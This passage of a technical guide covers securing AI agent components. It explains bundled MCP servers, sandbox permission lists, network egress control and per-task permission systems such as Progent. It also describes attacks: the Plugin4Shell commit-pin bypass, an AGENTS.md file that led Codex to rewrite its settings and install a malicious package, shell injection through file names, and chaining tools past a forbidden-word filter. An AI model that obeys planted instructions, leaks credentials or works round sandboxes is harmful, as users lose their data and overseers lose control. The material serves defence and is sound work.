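npm ci --ignore-scripts --allow-git=none --omit=dev
# Disconnect the network, compile the image program and add the model.
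tar -cf invoice-reader-1.5.0.tar invoice-reader/
sha256sum invoice-reader-1.5.0.tar
```

The last command prints the digest of the finished archive. Two builds from the same source can give different digests, often because the archive stores each file's modification time. Using fixed modification times and a fixed file order lets another person repeat the build and compare digests.

The digest is useful only if an attacker who replaces the archive cannot also replace the recorded digest. The office should therefore keep the digest with the approval record rather than copy it from the download page each time. A signature or a record of the build's origin can later help show who made an update.

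Checking the archive does not protect the files after somebody unpacks them. An administrator should install them in a folder that the user's account can read but not change. Otherwise the component, or any other program running under that account, could alter the approved code.

### The launch configuration before and after

The original entry asked npm for whatever release was current:

```json
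{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoice-reader": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/invoice-reader"]
    }
  }
}
```

The new entry starts two files that are already on the disk:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoice-reader": {
      "command": "/opt/invoice-reader/1.5.0/node",
      "args": ["/opt/invoice-reader/1.5.0/server.js"]
    }
  }
}
```

The package includes its own copy of Node.js, so an update to the machine's copy cannot change how the server runs. The code stays the same because the files are local, complete and protected from changes, while the version number in the path is only a label.

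The publisher then starts the server with the network disconnected, on an account that has never run it. An account that has run it before may have cached the model or a package that was left out of the component, which would hide the packaging mistake. The test should include one ordinary PDF and one scan, because the model loads only for the scan.

### What each kind of pin fixes

| Reference | What it fixes | What can still change |
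|---|---|---|
| Version number, such as `1.4.2` | One release of the named package | Its dependencies, and on some private registries the release itself |
| Movable tag, such as `latest`, or a branch | Only the name | Everything, whenever somebody moves the tag or adds to the branch |
| Git commit | Every file in one state of the repository | Packages and pages that those files refer to |
| Container digest | Every file in the image, including its system libraries | Anything the program downloads later, and folders or settings supplied at start |
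| Bundled copy | Every file in the bundle | Anything the program downloads later, and the files themselves if another program can write to them |

npm's public registry doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number, so the first row is stronger there than it looks. The user still relies on the registry to enforce that rule, whereas with a digest the user's own software can check the file.

A container digest and a bundled copy come closest to a self-contained component, but neither stops the program from requesting a settings file at start-up. The original invoice reader would still have requested its file inside a container pinned by digest. The address of a remote MCP server gives even less control over which code runs than a movable tag does, because the server's operator decides what runs there.

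### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

Git calculates a commit's ID from its contents and history, so in practice nobody can change the files and keep the same ID. A marketplace for coding-agent plugins can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit by listing that commit's ID, so that agents install the same files the reviewer saw.

On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw in this arrangement, which it named Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit, but none checked which commit it had received. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request lead to different files. Git returned no error, so the agent installed those files and still showed the plugin as pinned. In Gemini CLI's variant of the flaw, the agent fetched the right commit but could then install another.

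The missing check is one line. After Git has put the files in place, and before the agent loads any of them, the agent asks for the full ID of the commit it now has and stops unless this matches the pin:

```sh
[ "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PINNED_COMMIT" ] || exit 1
```

An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository, which they could get by being its author, stealing a maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned address. After that, according to AIR, the attack required no action from a user who had the plugin installed. It could work even if the marketplace was honest. The marketplace could reduce the risk for three of the agents by restricting which hosting services plugins come from, but only a change in the agent itself restores the pin.

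AIR had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, but OpenAI's public changelog independently lists a change to verify plugin commits. The technology site Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September, and Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) gives a later view of Copilot:

| Agent | Fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but its release notes do not mention it |
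| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the check, and AIR verified it in August |
| GitHub Copilot | None known | AIR reported no fix in September, and the release notes for 23 to 28 November mention none |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR in August that it was retiring the program and would not patch it |

Copilot may have received a fix in another release or without a note, as Claude Code did. Until GitHub confirms a fix, Copilot users should not rely on a commit pin alone. Digital Matters also found no vendor advisory and no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a flaw. A scanner that searches for CVEs would therefore probably miss an old version of any of the four agents, so an administrator has to compare version numbers directly.

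The packaged invoice reader avoids this problem because no agent fetches it from Git. Its installer could still have the same kind of flaw, though, if it recorded the archive's digest but never compared it with the file it received.

### Binary, container or source bundle

The publisher can ship a self-contained component as a single executable file, a container image or a folder of source code with its dependencies. The sizes below are rough figures for a small JavaScript server, not including a text-recognition model.

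| | Single binary | Container image | Source bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 MB, mostly the language runtime | Often 200 MB or more, including parts of an operating system | A few megabytes, or about 100 MB with its own runtime |
| Review | Hard to read, so the reviewer needs the source and a way to repeat the build | The reviewer can list and open the files, but many belong to the operating system | The reviewer reads the same files that will run |
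| Repair | The publisher rebuilds the whole file | Somebody rebuilds the image, and a scanner can usually list its outdated packages | Somebody replaces one library and records a new digest |

A small program written in a language such as Go or Rust needs no separate runtime, and its binary may be only a few megabytes. The small size does not make the binary easier to review.

Any of these can hide old libraries from users. When a flaw in a PDF library becomes public, an office needs to know whether its invoice reader contains that version. The publisher should therefore include the lock file in the package, where a scanner or a person can search it. The publisher should also list the versions of the model, the image program and Node.js, which npm's lock file doesn't cover.

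A source bundle with its own runtime is probably the best choice for the invoice reader, mainly because a reviewer can read what will run. A component that needs many system libraries, such as a browser automation tool, is easier to ship as a container.

### Data from live services

Some components need the network for data even when the package contains all their code and instructions. A search tool has to fetch current results, and a mail tool has to contact the mail server. Whether the material a component receives counts as data, or as code or instructions, depends on how the component uses it.

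| What arrives | How the component uses it | Can it stay online? |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange rate | The program accepts one number within set limits | Yes |
| Search results or mail | The program returns text to the model | Yes, as material from strangers |
| A tool description | The model reads it as guidance on using the tool | No, it belongs in the package |
| A program or plugin | The machine executes it | No, it belongs in the package |
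| A web page in a browser tool | The browser runs the page's scripts inside its own sandbox | Yes, if the browser keeps them there |

The exchange rate is safest because the program can reject anything that isn't a plausible number. A wrong rate could still cause a wrong payment, but it couldn't make the program perform a new kind of action.

The program handles mail and search results as data, but they can contain a prompt injection, and packaging cannot prevent that. Packaging does ensure that the component's own files contain no instruction for the model to obey this text, and that the text reaches the model as a tool's result, not as part of the tool's description.

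The operator of a remote MCP server supplies both the data and the tool definitions. If the service behind the server has an ordinary API, a developer can write a small local MCP server that calls it. The tool definitions and the code that handles replies then stay in a package that somebody can review, and only requests and results cross the network. The developer has to update the package when the API changes. The operator still sees every request and can return false or manipulative results, so using a local server still requires trusting the service.

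## Choosing the permissions each component gets

The packaged invoice reader no longer loads anything after approval, but it still runs under the user's account. If a malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the text-extraction library, the sender can access everything that account can. A permission list limits that access to what the component needs to read an invoice.

### From a task to a permission list

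1. List the operations the task needs, in plain words.
2. Write down the files, processes, credentials and tools that each operation uses.
3. Deny everything else.
4. Enforce the list with something other than the model.

A permission list is better based on the component's task than on the program's current behaviour. The original invoice reader contacted its publisher's website every time it started, and a list copied from its behaviour would have allowed that. Each entry should also be specific, because "reads files" could mean one folder or the whole disk.

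The fourth step rules out relying on instructions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt as "a request, not an enforcement mechanism". A model told to leave private keys alone will usually do so, but a prompt injection may cause it to access them, and a component's code never reads the prompt. Training helps a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more authority than each task needs. Over 400 tasks, the rate at which it exceeded that authority fell by 6.99 percentage points. They recommend adding such training to permission checks and sandboxes, not replacing them with it.

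### The invoice reader's list

The packaged server opens PDFs, turns scanned pages into images, recognises the text and returns three values. It needs the following:

| Resource | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read | It contains the PDFs |
| The server's own folder | Read and run | It contains the code, image program, model and settings |
| System libraries | Read | Node.js needs them to start |
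| Temporary folder | Read and write, emptied when the server stops | Text recognition stores page images there |
| Standard input and output | Use | The agent's application sends requests this way |
| All other files | None | |
| Shells and other programs | None | |
| Passwords, keys and environment variables | None | |
| Network | None | |
| Clipboard, camera and screen | None | |
| Tools offered to the model | `read_invoice` only | |

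On Debian Linux, an administrator can enforce the lines about files, programs and the network with bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program inside a sandbox:

```sh
bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr/lib /usr/lib --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --ro-bind /usr/lib64 /usr/lib64 --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /opt/invoice-reader/1.5.0 /app \
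  --ro-bind /home/ana/invoices /invoices \
  /app/node /app/server.js
```

Each `--ro-bind` gives the server read-only access to one folder. The server cannot access any folder the command leaves out, including the one where Debian keeps its shells. `--clearenv` removes the environment variables, and `--unshare-all` cuts the server off from the network and from other processes. The administrator puts this command in the application's launch entry so the application always starts the server inside the sandbox.

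Suppose a malicious PDF takes over the server anyway. The hijacked copy could still:

- read every invoice in the folder, including those the user did not ask about
- return a false supplier, date or amount, for this invoice and for later ones until the server restarts
- return a prompt injection, which might persuade the agent to send invoices out with a mail tool
- write a program to the temporary folder and run it under the same limits
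- use up memory and processor time, unless the administrator also limits those

It could not alter the invoices, read private keys, connect to an outside address or leave a copy of itself for the next start. The office could reduce the first two risks further by starting a fresh server for each invoice and making only that file visible. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, which is to give a program the right to use one particular file.

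The sandbox limits the server but not the agent. If the agent can also send mail and read contracts, the third item on the list is still serious, so the agent needs its own permission list.

### Generating lists for existing servers

Writing one permission list by hand is quick. For *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), two researchers wrote lists for 48 popular MCP servers, taking about 20 minutes for each. The team also built a generator that reads a server's source code and documentation, then chooses from a fixed set of permissions, such as reading files or running commands. One model drafts five lists, and a second model merges them.

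The other half of AgentBound starts the unmodified server in a Docker container that denies everything outside the list. The list is general, so the user decides at start-up which folder "read files" refers to, or which address the server may contact.

The researchers took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and could download 296. According to the generated lists, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed access to environment variables, 74.1% needed to read files and 49.3% needed to write them. Few needed to run commands or start other processes. A server that runs under the user's account normally has all of these permissions, so most popular servers have at least some they never use.

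The paper's 80.9% accuracy figure for the generated lists comes from developers' replies, not from a check of all 296 servers. The researchers sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Of the 25 who did, 17 accepted the list, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% is 17 out of the 21 who decided, and with so few answers the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 92%. One developer objected that a server should get only the environment variables it uses. AgentBound addresses this by having the user name the variables at start-up.

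The figure was higher in the comparison with the handwritten lists, where the generated lists matched on 787 of 816 individual permissions (96.5%) and were identical for 28 of the 48 servers. Much of this agreement is on permissions that neither list grants, since a typical server needs only about three of the 17. But most of the errors were in the safer direction. The generator left out a needed permission 23 times, which a user would soon notice, and added an unnecessary one six times.

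Bühler and colleagues then ran malicious servers inside the container:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A server reads a private key and sends it out | Blocked |
| Map and weather servers switch to an attacker's address | Blocked |
| A tool description changes after approval and asks for system files | Blocked |
| A clock server's description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool | Not blocked |
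| An attacker puts database commands into a chat server's input | Not blocked |

In the public attack collections, AgentBound blocked nine attacks, all of which needed a file, command or address outside the list of permitted resources. It could not stop an attack that used only permitted resources. For example, the clock server needed no extra access of its own, because another server made the payment. An attacker who found a flaw in Docker could also escape the container.

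The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start, depending on the server and machine. After that, each operation took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux, far less than a model takes to answer. The design is not fully self-contained, because the container downloads the server from npm or PyPI when it starts, before it closes the network. A malicious new release can therefore still get in, although the container then limits what it can do. Supplying the server as a complete package would remove this download.

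### Fewer tools, narrower tools

A permission list cannot stop misuse of what it grants, so developers should design tools that need few permissions. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 90,200 tools in 10,121 MCP servers, or about nine per server. Installing a server for one tool normally offers the model the other eight as well, unless the application can switch them off individually. A task may need several of them, but a prompt injection can use any tool left on.

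A tool that runs any shell command is the hardest to restrict. Zha and colleagues describe a server whose `execute_command` tool refuses commands containing forbidden words such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can have the agent use the server's `write_file` tool to write a script containing `rm` and then run the script by name, so the forbidden word never appears in the command. A tool such as `read_invoice` avoids this because it performs one operation and accepts one file name.

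Reading and writing should also be separate tools. Suppose the publisher adds a tool called `manage_invoice`, with a parameter that selects "read", "rename" or "delete". An application that records approval by tool name cannot allow reading without also allowing renaming and deletion. If the publisher offers `read_invoice` and `delete_invoice` instead, the office can approve one without the other, and the server that reads invoices can keep its read-only view of the folder. Deletion should then run in a separate server with its own permissions, because two tools in one process share that process's access.

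Credentials should be limited in the same way. The invoice reader has none. If the office later adds a server that enters invoices into an accounting service, its token should work only for that service and let it create entries but not payments. The token should expire soon, perhaps after an hour, so that a stolen copy quickly becomes useless. Limiting what the token can do matters more than a short lifetime, because an attacker who controls the running server can use each new token as it arrives.

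*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however capable the agent is. This matters especially for skills. Of 264 ClawHub skills in which Li, Guo and colleagues had confirmed an exploitable flaw, 46% contained code that both read a secret and used the network, so a single injected command could have read the secret and sent it out.

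### Passing arguments as a list

Many agents run a skill by writing a command and passing it to a shell, which interprets the text before it starts any program. If a supplier sends a file named `march-$(whoami).pdf` and the agent puts that name into a command without suitable quotation marks, the shell runs `whoami` first and inserts its output. An attacker could replace `whoami` with a damaging command.

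The same mistake can occur inside a component. When the invoice reader starts its image program, the publisher could write either of these lines:

```js
exec(`${imageProgram} ${file}`);      // a shell interprets the file name
execFile(imageProgram, [file]);      // the program receives the name as plain text
```

The second line passes the arguments as a list, so no shell is involved. The server should also give the file's full path, since some programs treat a name that begins with a dash as an option.

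Li, Guo and colleagues used a live agent to test how often this matters. They randomly sampled 200 of the ClawHub skills that their scanner had flagged for passing an agent's input into a command or running it as code. The agent ran every command through a shell. It read outside content with a harmless payload in one field, usually a command that would create a marker file. Each skill got three trials with only the payload and three in which the content also told the agent to copy the field unchanged.

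| Outcome | Skills | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload ran, but not through the skill's own flaw | 87 | 43.5% |
| Payload could run through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 5.0% |
| Payload reached the flaw, but a dependency was missing | 18 | 9.0% |
| A check in the skill stopped it | 18 | 9.0% |
| The agent never got the payload to the flaw | 67 | 33.5% |

The payload ran for 97 skills (48.5%). For 95 of them, the agent put the attacker's text unquoted into its own command, and its shell ran the payload before the skill started. The skill's code made little difference, as the researchers found no real flaw in 56 of the 97 when they checked by hand.

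The researchers then ran the 97 skills again with the shell, and the payload ran for 92 of them (94.8%). It ran for only 10 (10.3%), all with a confirmed flaw, when they replaced the shell with a tool that accepted a program and a list of arguments and blocked attempts to start a shell. This one change to the agent stopped about nine tenths of the successful attacks without changes to any skill, though the remaining ten skills need fixes in their own code.

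The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Current models would probably recognise more of the payloads, so 48.5% is a poor estimate for an agent in use today. In a small pilot, the larger gpt-4o refused to pass on values that were obviously code, even when the content included instructions to do so. But the researchers warn that a stronger model may still pass on a payload that looks like an ordinary argument. Passing arguments as a list works for any model because it does not depend on the model recognising the payload.

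A coding agent often needs a shell for tasks such as combining several commands. Its developer can keep a sandboxed shell for the agent's own work and use lists of arguments instead of a shell for installed skills.

### Settings the agent cannot edit

None of these limits lasts if the agent can change the file that contains them. The attack that Forever Security reported in October 2026 used this weakness. Forever Security's product had stopped Codex from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package, on a customer's machine. The order to install it came from AGENTS.md, an instruction file in the Downloads folder, which Codex trusts once the user has worked there.

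According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, the file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, register an MCP server chosen by the attacker, and then install the package. An entry in machine-wide settings can affect later sessions in other folders, even after the user has deleted the file from Downloads.

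The researchers repeated the attack in an isolated machine, and Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator. The researchers also wrote a similar file, which no attacker is known to have used, for Anthropic's Claude Code. In about half of those tests, Claude Code changed its settings and sent its traffic to the researchers' server, which exposed the user's login token.

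Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, so the conditions for the attack may be common. The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents follow instruction files by design. That may be true of reading the file, but registering a new server also requires write access to the settings, which an administrator can remove.

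The agent's process should therefore be able to read, but not write, its settings, the permission list, the launch entries, the folders that contain installed skills and the scripts that run when the user logs in. If the agent runs under the account that owns these files, ordinary file permissions are not enough to protect them, so either a different account has to own them or a sandbox has to make them read-only. Users then have to add servers themselves instead of asking the agent, which is a small inconvenience because most people rarely add them.

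### Permissions for each call

A fixed list of permissions suits the invoice reader because its job never changes. Choosing permissions for an editing tool is harder, because writing to a shell's start-up file is usually a bad sign but is sometimes what the user asked for. Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University designed a system that can set different permissions for every call (*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, 2026).

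It begins with an analysis program that follows every path through the tool's code and summarises what the tool might do, such as write files or use the network. This can reveal behaviour that the tool's description omits. In one example, a tool described as writing a file also reports its use to an outside address. But the analysis cannot determine which file a future call will write, so by itself it would have to reject many legitimate calls.

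The developer therefore wraps each such operation in its own small sandbox, which takes its rules from the call. The analysis checks that every one has a sandbox and that the code cannot alter the rules. When the agent calls the tool, the user's application compares the summary with the current policy and sends the rules with the request. One call can then be allowed to write to the start-up file, and the next only to the project folder.

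Adam and colleagues compared four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with a version the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes together | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

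The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and replayed recorded sessions, so the perfect score shows that the design can work but doesn't measure how often it would. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which most MCP servers are written in. Tool developers have to change their code. For a remote server, the user would also need proof that the operator runs the code that the program analysed. The system assumes that somebody has written a correct policy for each call.

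### Permissions for each task

The main difficulty with general agents is deciding where that policy should come from, because their task changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Nobody could have listed these permissions when the agent was installed.

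*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent's task arrives as text a computer can read. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task, but software can do this for an agent. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this.

Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of rules about tool names and arguments. If the user asks what a paper supplier charged in March, the policy might allow `read_invoice` only for files whose names begin with `march-`. An ordinary program checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none. If an invoice contains an instruction to email the user's contracts, the agent may try to call `send_email`, but the program blocks the call because no rule allows it.

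Some tasks reveal their needs only along the way. A user may ask the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, and the agent has to read the email to find out what that involves. Progent lets the model propose a new policy after each tool result. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent replaces *P* with a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

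so that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. A solver, which is a program that decides such logical questions, makes the comparison. Anything else counts as a widening and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink, even if an injected instruction has misled the model that writes the policies.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed its ordinary tasks about as often. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. A simpler defence that removed whole tools before each task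 was less secure and less useful, because it could not allow a tool for some arguments and forbid it for others.

These experiments used gpt-4o, also from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent therefore gives a smaller benefit in percentage points when the model resists injection better. It also stopped a slightly smaller share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, about 93% compared with 97% for gpt-4o.

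*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because a hostile tool result may lead the system to loosen its rules. The solver's check prevents this loosening only if whoever reviews the looser rules refuses them. Progent also cannot control what a component's code does after an allowed call. A hijacked invoice reader could receive a permitted `read_invoice` request and then do anything its process can do, so the reader still needs the sandbox.

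Later designs give the model less influence over the rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts policies in advance, and a solver checks them before use. During a task, the model only translates the situation into fixed categories, which the system checks against the policies. *Trident* (2026) sets a permanent ceiling on permissions and provides a library of rule templates. A model can choose templates for a task and narrow them, but it cannot write or widen one. For example, even if the ceiling allows one payment to a known supplier, the agent can't pay anyone until the task activates a payment rule. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) builds each short-lived permission from four sources, including the user's request and the tool's definition. Each source can fill in only its own part, so text in a tool definition cannot supply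 a part that must come from the user.

A ceiling on permissions seems the most practical of these ideas for an office without a research team. An administrator can usually name things the agent should never do, such as read private keys or pay a new supplier, even if they don't know what it will do tomorrow.

### Approval requests

Somebody still has to approve any expansion of per-task permissions. Adam and colleagues note that people get tired of permission prompts when they see many of them, and that a prompt showing a shell command relies on the user understanding the command. Somebody who has approved fifty harmless requests will probably approve the next one without reading it.

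Progent reduces the number of approval requests, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed one. The number of prompts a person would see in a working day also depends on how many tasks and updates there are. The 1.0% result came from a simulated user who approved everything, so most of the protection did not depend on an attentive user. This is probably because the model that wrote the policies rarely proposed what the attacker wanted. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every update that widened it, but a careful researcher in an experiment is likely to do better than a busy employee.

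Progent can also automatically refuse every widening of permissions. This was the most secure of its automatic settings, but the agent could not finish some tasks. An office could use that setting for unattended agents and reserve approval prompts for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. It should not let one agent approve another's requests. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, this kind of check fails when agents can route approvals through one another.

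The invoice reader needs no prompts in normal use. The administrator approves its permission list once, and the sandbox refuses anything else without asking.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Two tools that a reviewer was right to approve individually can be dangerous together. For example, if one tool runs approved scripts and another can change those scripts, an agent with both can run arbitrary code, though neither tool allows this alone.

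Zha and colleagues built a scanner to look for such combinations within a single MCP server. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, and 8,422 of those reports (31%) involved a chain of tools. The researchers tested reports from 100 of the servers in a sandbox and confirmed 19 of 20 chains, though this is a small sample. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, the attack failed every time, so the danger came from the combination. The scanner did not look for chains across servers, which an agent can form just as easily.

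A combination of permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. Adam and colleagues asked an agent using Claude 4.5 Haiku to set up a new project with a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private key, which the agent published. Both requests were reasonable, and coding agents normally have permission to copy files and publish code.

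A reviewer cannot examine every combination, but some patterns are worth checking each time. One is a place that one tool can write to and another tool runs code or takes instructions from. Another is an agent that can access private data, read material from strangers and communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in that material that makes the agent send the data out. Removing any one of these three abilities blocks this route. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), which takes this second pattern from earlier work, recommends being selective about which tools are on.

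The invoice reader supplies two of the three, because invoices are private and come from outside the office. The mail tool would add the third, a way to send data out. The office can leave mail off while the agent works on invoices, or allow the agent to email only the accounts department. With mail restricted to accounts, a malicious invoice could still lead the agent to send a colleague a misleading message, but the agent could not use the mail tool to send anything to the supplier who wrote the invoice.

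## Restricting network access while the agent runs

Withholding the mail tool blocks only one way for data to leave. Any program with a network connection can send data to an attacker or download new code, even if the model has no tool for doing so. Egress control means deciding which outside addresses a program may connect to, and many components should not be allowed to connect to any.

The publisher of the packaged invoice reader promises that the server downloads nothing. A reviewer can test this by reading the code and starting the server offline, but might miss a download that happens only when a PDF is damaged. If the operating system blocks network access whenever the server runs, any download will fail, even one that the publisher hid or the reviewer missed.

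### Four ways to control connections

The simplest method is to give the process no network access. On Linux, the `--unshare-all` option in the invoice reader's launch command puts the server in its own network namespace, a private copy of the network system with no link to the outside. This avoids the risk of mistakes in a list of allowed connections. The process may still reach other programs on the same machine through Unix sockets, which look like files. Anthropic warns that giving a sandbox access to Docker's socket effectively gives it access to the whole host.

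A container or virtual machine (VM) puts a boundary around a larger group of programs, which suits an agent that needs a shell and compilers. Either may still have internet access. An ordinary Docker container usually does until somebody disables its network or adds a firewall. Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw may let malicious code escape. A VM has its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break the virtualisation software to reach the host.

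When a program needs a few outside services, a proxy can check each connection against an allowlist. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the sandboxed program has no other route to the network. If a connection is encrypted, the proxy can normally read the requested hostname but not which page the program opened or what it sent. Programs that ignore proxy settings, such as most database drivers, can't connect at all, which is inconvenient but prevents them from bypassing the allowlist.

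A request broker is a narrower option that accepts one kind of request from the sandboxed program, checks the contents, adds the credential and sends the request itself. In Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code, for example, a GitHub proxy keeps the user's real token outside the VM. It serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it blocks branch deletion. A hijacked agent can still make any request the broker permits, but it cannot steal the token and use it elsewhere.

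| Mechanism | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because every outside connection fails | Data that leaves through results, shared files or sockets |
| Container or VM with a firewall | Address, port and amount of data | Usually the domain name, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Proxy with an allowlist | The domain name the program requests | The page, account and content, unless the proxy decrypts the traffic |
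| Request broker | Every field of the request | Whether permitted values are true |

### Installing first, then disconnecting

Coding agents usually need packages before they can build or test anything. The two-phase design provides a network connection while a script installs them and removes it before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, does this:

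1. Codex prepares a container with a copy of the user's repository.
2. A setup script installs the dependencies, with full internet access and any secrets it needs, such as a password for a private registry.
3. Codex removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, turns off internet access.
4. The agent edits and tests the code with what is already in the container.

A prompt injection that the agent reads in step 4 can't make it download a program or send the code to an outside server. The secrets are also gone by then, unless the setup script wrote them to a file. Ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task, so users should not put keys in them.

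The setup phase remains exposed, because a malicious package that runs then has access to both the internet and the secrets. The setup script should therefore install from a lock file, with the packages' own install scripts turned off. Codex also keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours and reuses it for later tasks. On business plans, colleagues share this cached copy, so one bad installation can affect several people's work.

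Claude Code's cloud sessions have a similar setup phase, and Anthropic reuses the resulting disk image for about a week. But by default, the agent can still reach a long list of package registries, code hosts and cloud services after setup. This makes it easier to add a missing package halfway through a task, but it also lets the agent install a bad one.

### What the main coding agents block by default

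By late 2026 most of the main coding agents had some form of network restriction, but the defaults and coverage differed widely. The restrictions often don't cover components, because the agent's application starts them separately from the commands the model runs.

When Claude Code runs on a user's own machine, its sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026. Once the user turns it on, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It does not cover hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events), local MCP servers or the background monitors in plugins, all of which run with the user's full access.

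Codex turns the network off for local commands by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the user turns it on, commands get an unrestricted connection and any list of domains has no effect, unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature. Cursor's default is "deny", and it also blocks private network addresses, according to its *sandbox.json reference*.

GitHub turns on a firewall for its Copilot cloud agent, with a recommended allowlist that includes common package registries. The firewall does not cover MCP servers or setup steps. The *MCP configuration reference* for the editor VS Code describes a separate sandbox for local MCP servers on macOS and Linux, which the user has to enable for each server. Once the user enables it, VS Code stops asking for confirmation before that server's tool calls.

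Running an agent in a VM may not isolate the MCP servers it uses. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in VMs and blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. But local MCP servers registered with Docker's MCP gateway run on the host, outside the VM, as described in Docker's *MCP gateway*.

| Product | Default network access for commands | Hooks, plugins and local MCP servers |
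|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Unrestricted, because the sandbox is off | Outside the sandbox even when it is on |
| Claude Code, cloud | A long list of permitted hosts | Repository hooks run inside the VM, but MCP connectors bypass the list |
| Codex, local | None | The documented limits apply to commands and their child processes |
| Codex, cloud | None after setup | Setup scripts have full access before the agent starts |
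| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub and a recommended list | MCP servers and setup steps are outside |
| Cursor | None unless a rule allows it | The documented limits apply to sandboxed commands |
| VS Code, local MCP servers | Does not apply | Unrestricted until the user enables the server's own sandbox |
| Docker Sandboxes | None unless a rule allows it | Local servers on its gateway run outside the VM |

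The Codex entries are based on documentation from June 2026 and the Copilot entry on documentation from April, so an administrator should check both again. For Codex and Cursor, it is safer to assume that a separately started server is outside the sandbox until a test shows otherwise.

The office can restrict such a server by running the whole agent, including its servers, inside one container or VM, or by putting a sandbox in the server's own launch command, as the invoice reader does with bubblewrap. Anthropic has published the sandbox program that Claude Code uses, which can wrap an MCP server in the same way. A server started with `npx` would then need the npm registry on its allowlist, but a self-contained one would not.

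Remote MCP servers need another check because their connections may not start on the user's machine. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so the session's allowlist doesn't apply to it. Disabling an unwanted connector is the only dependable way to block its traffic.

Administrators should also check whether commands can run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, unless an existing rule already permits the command. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is set to `true`, in which case Claude Code doesn't start either.

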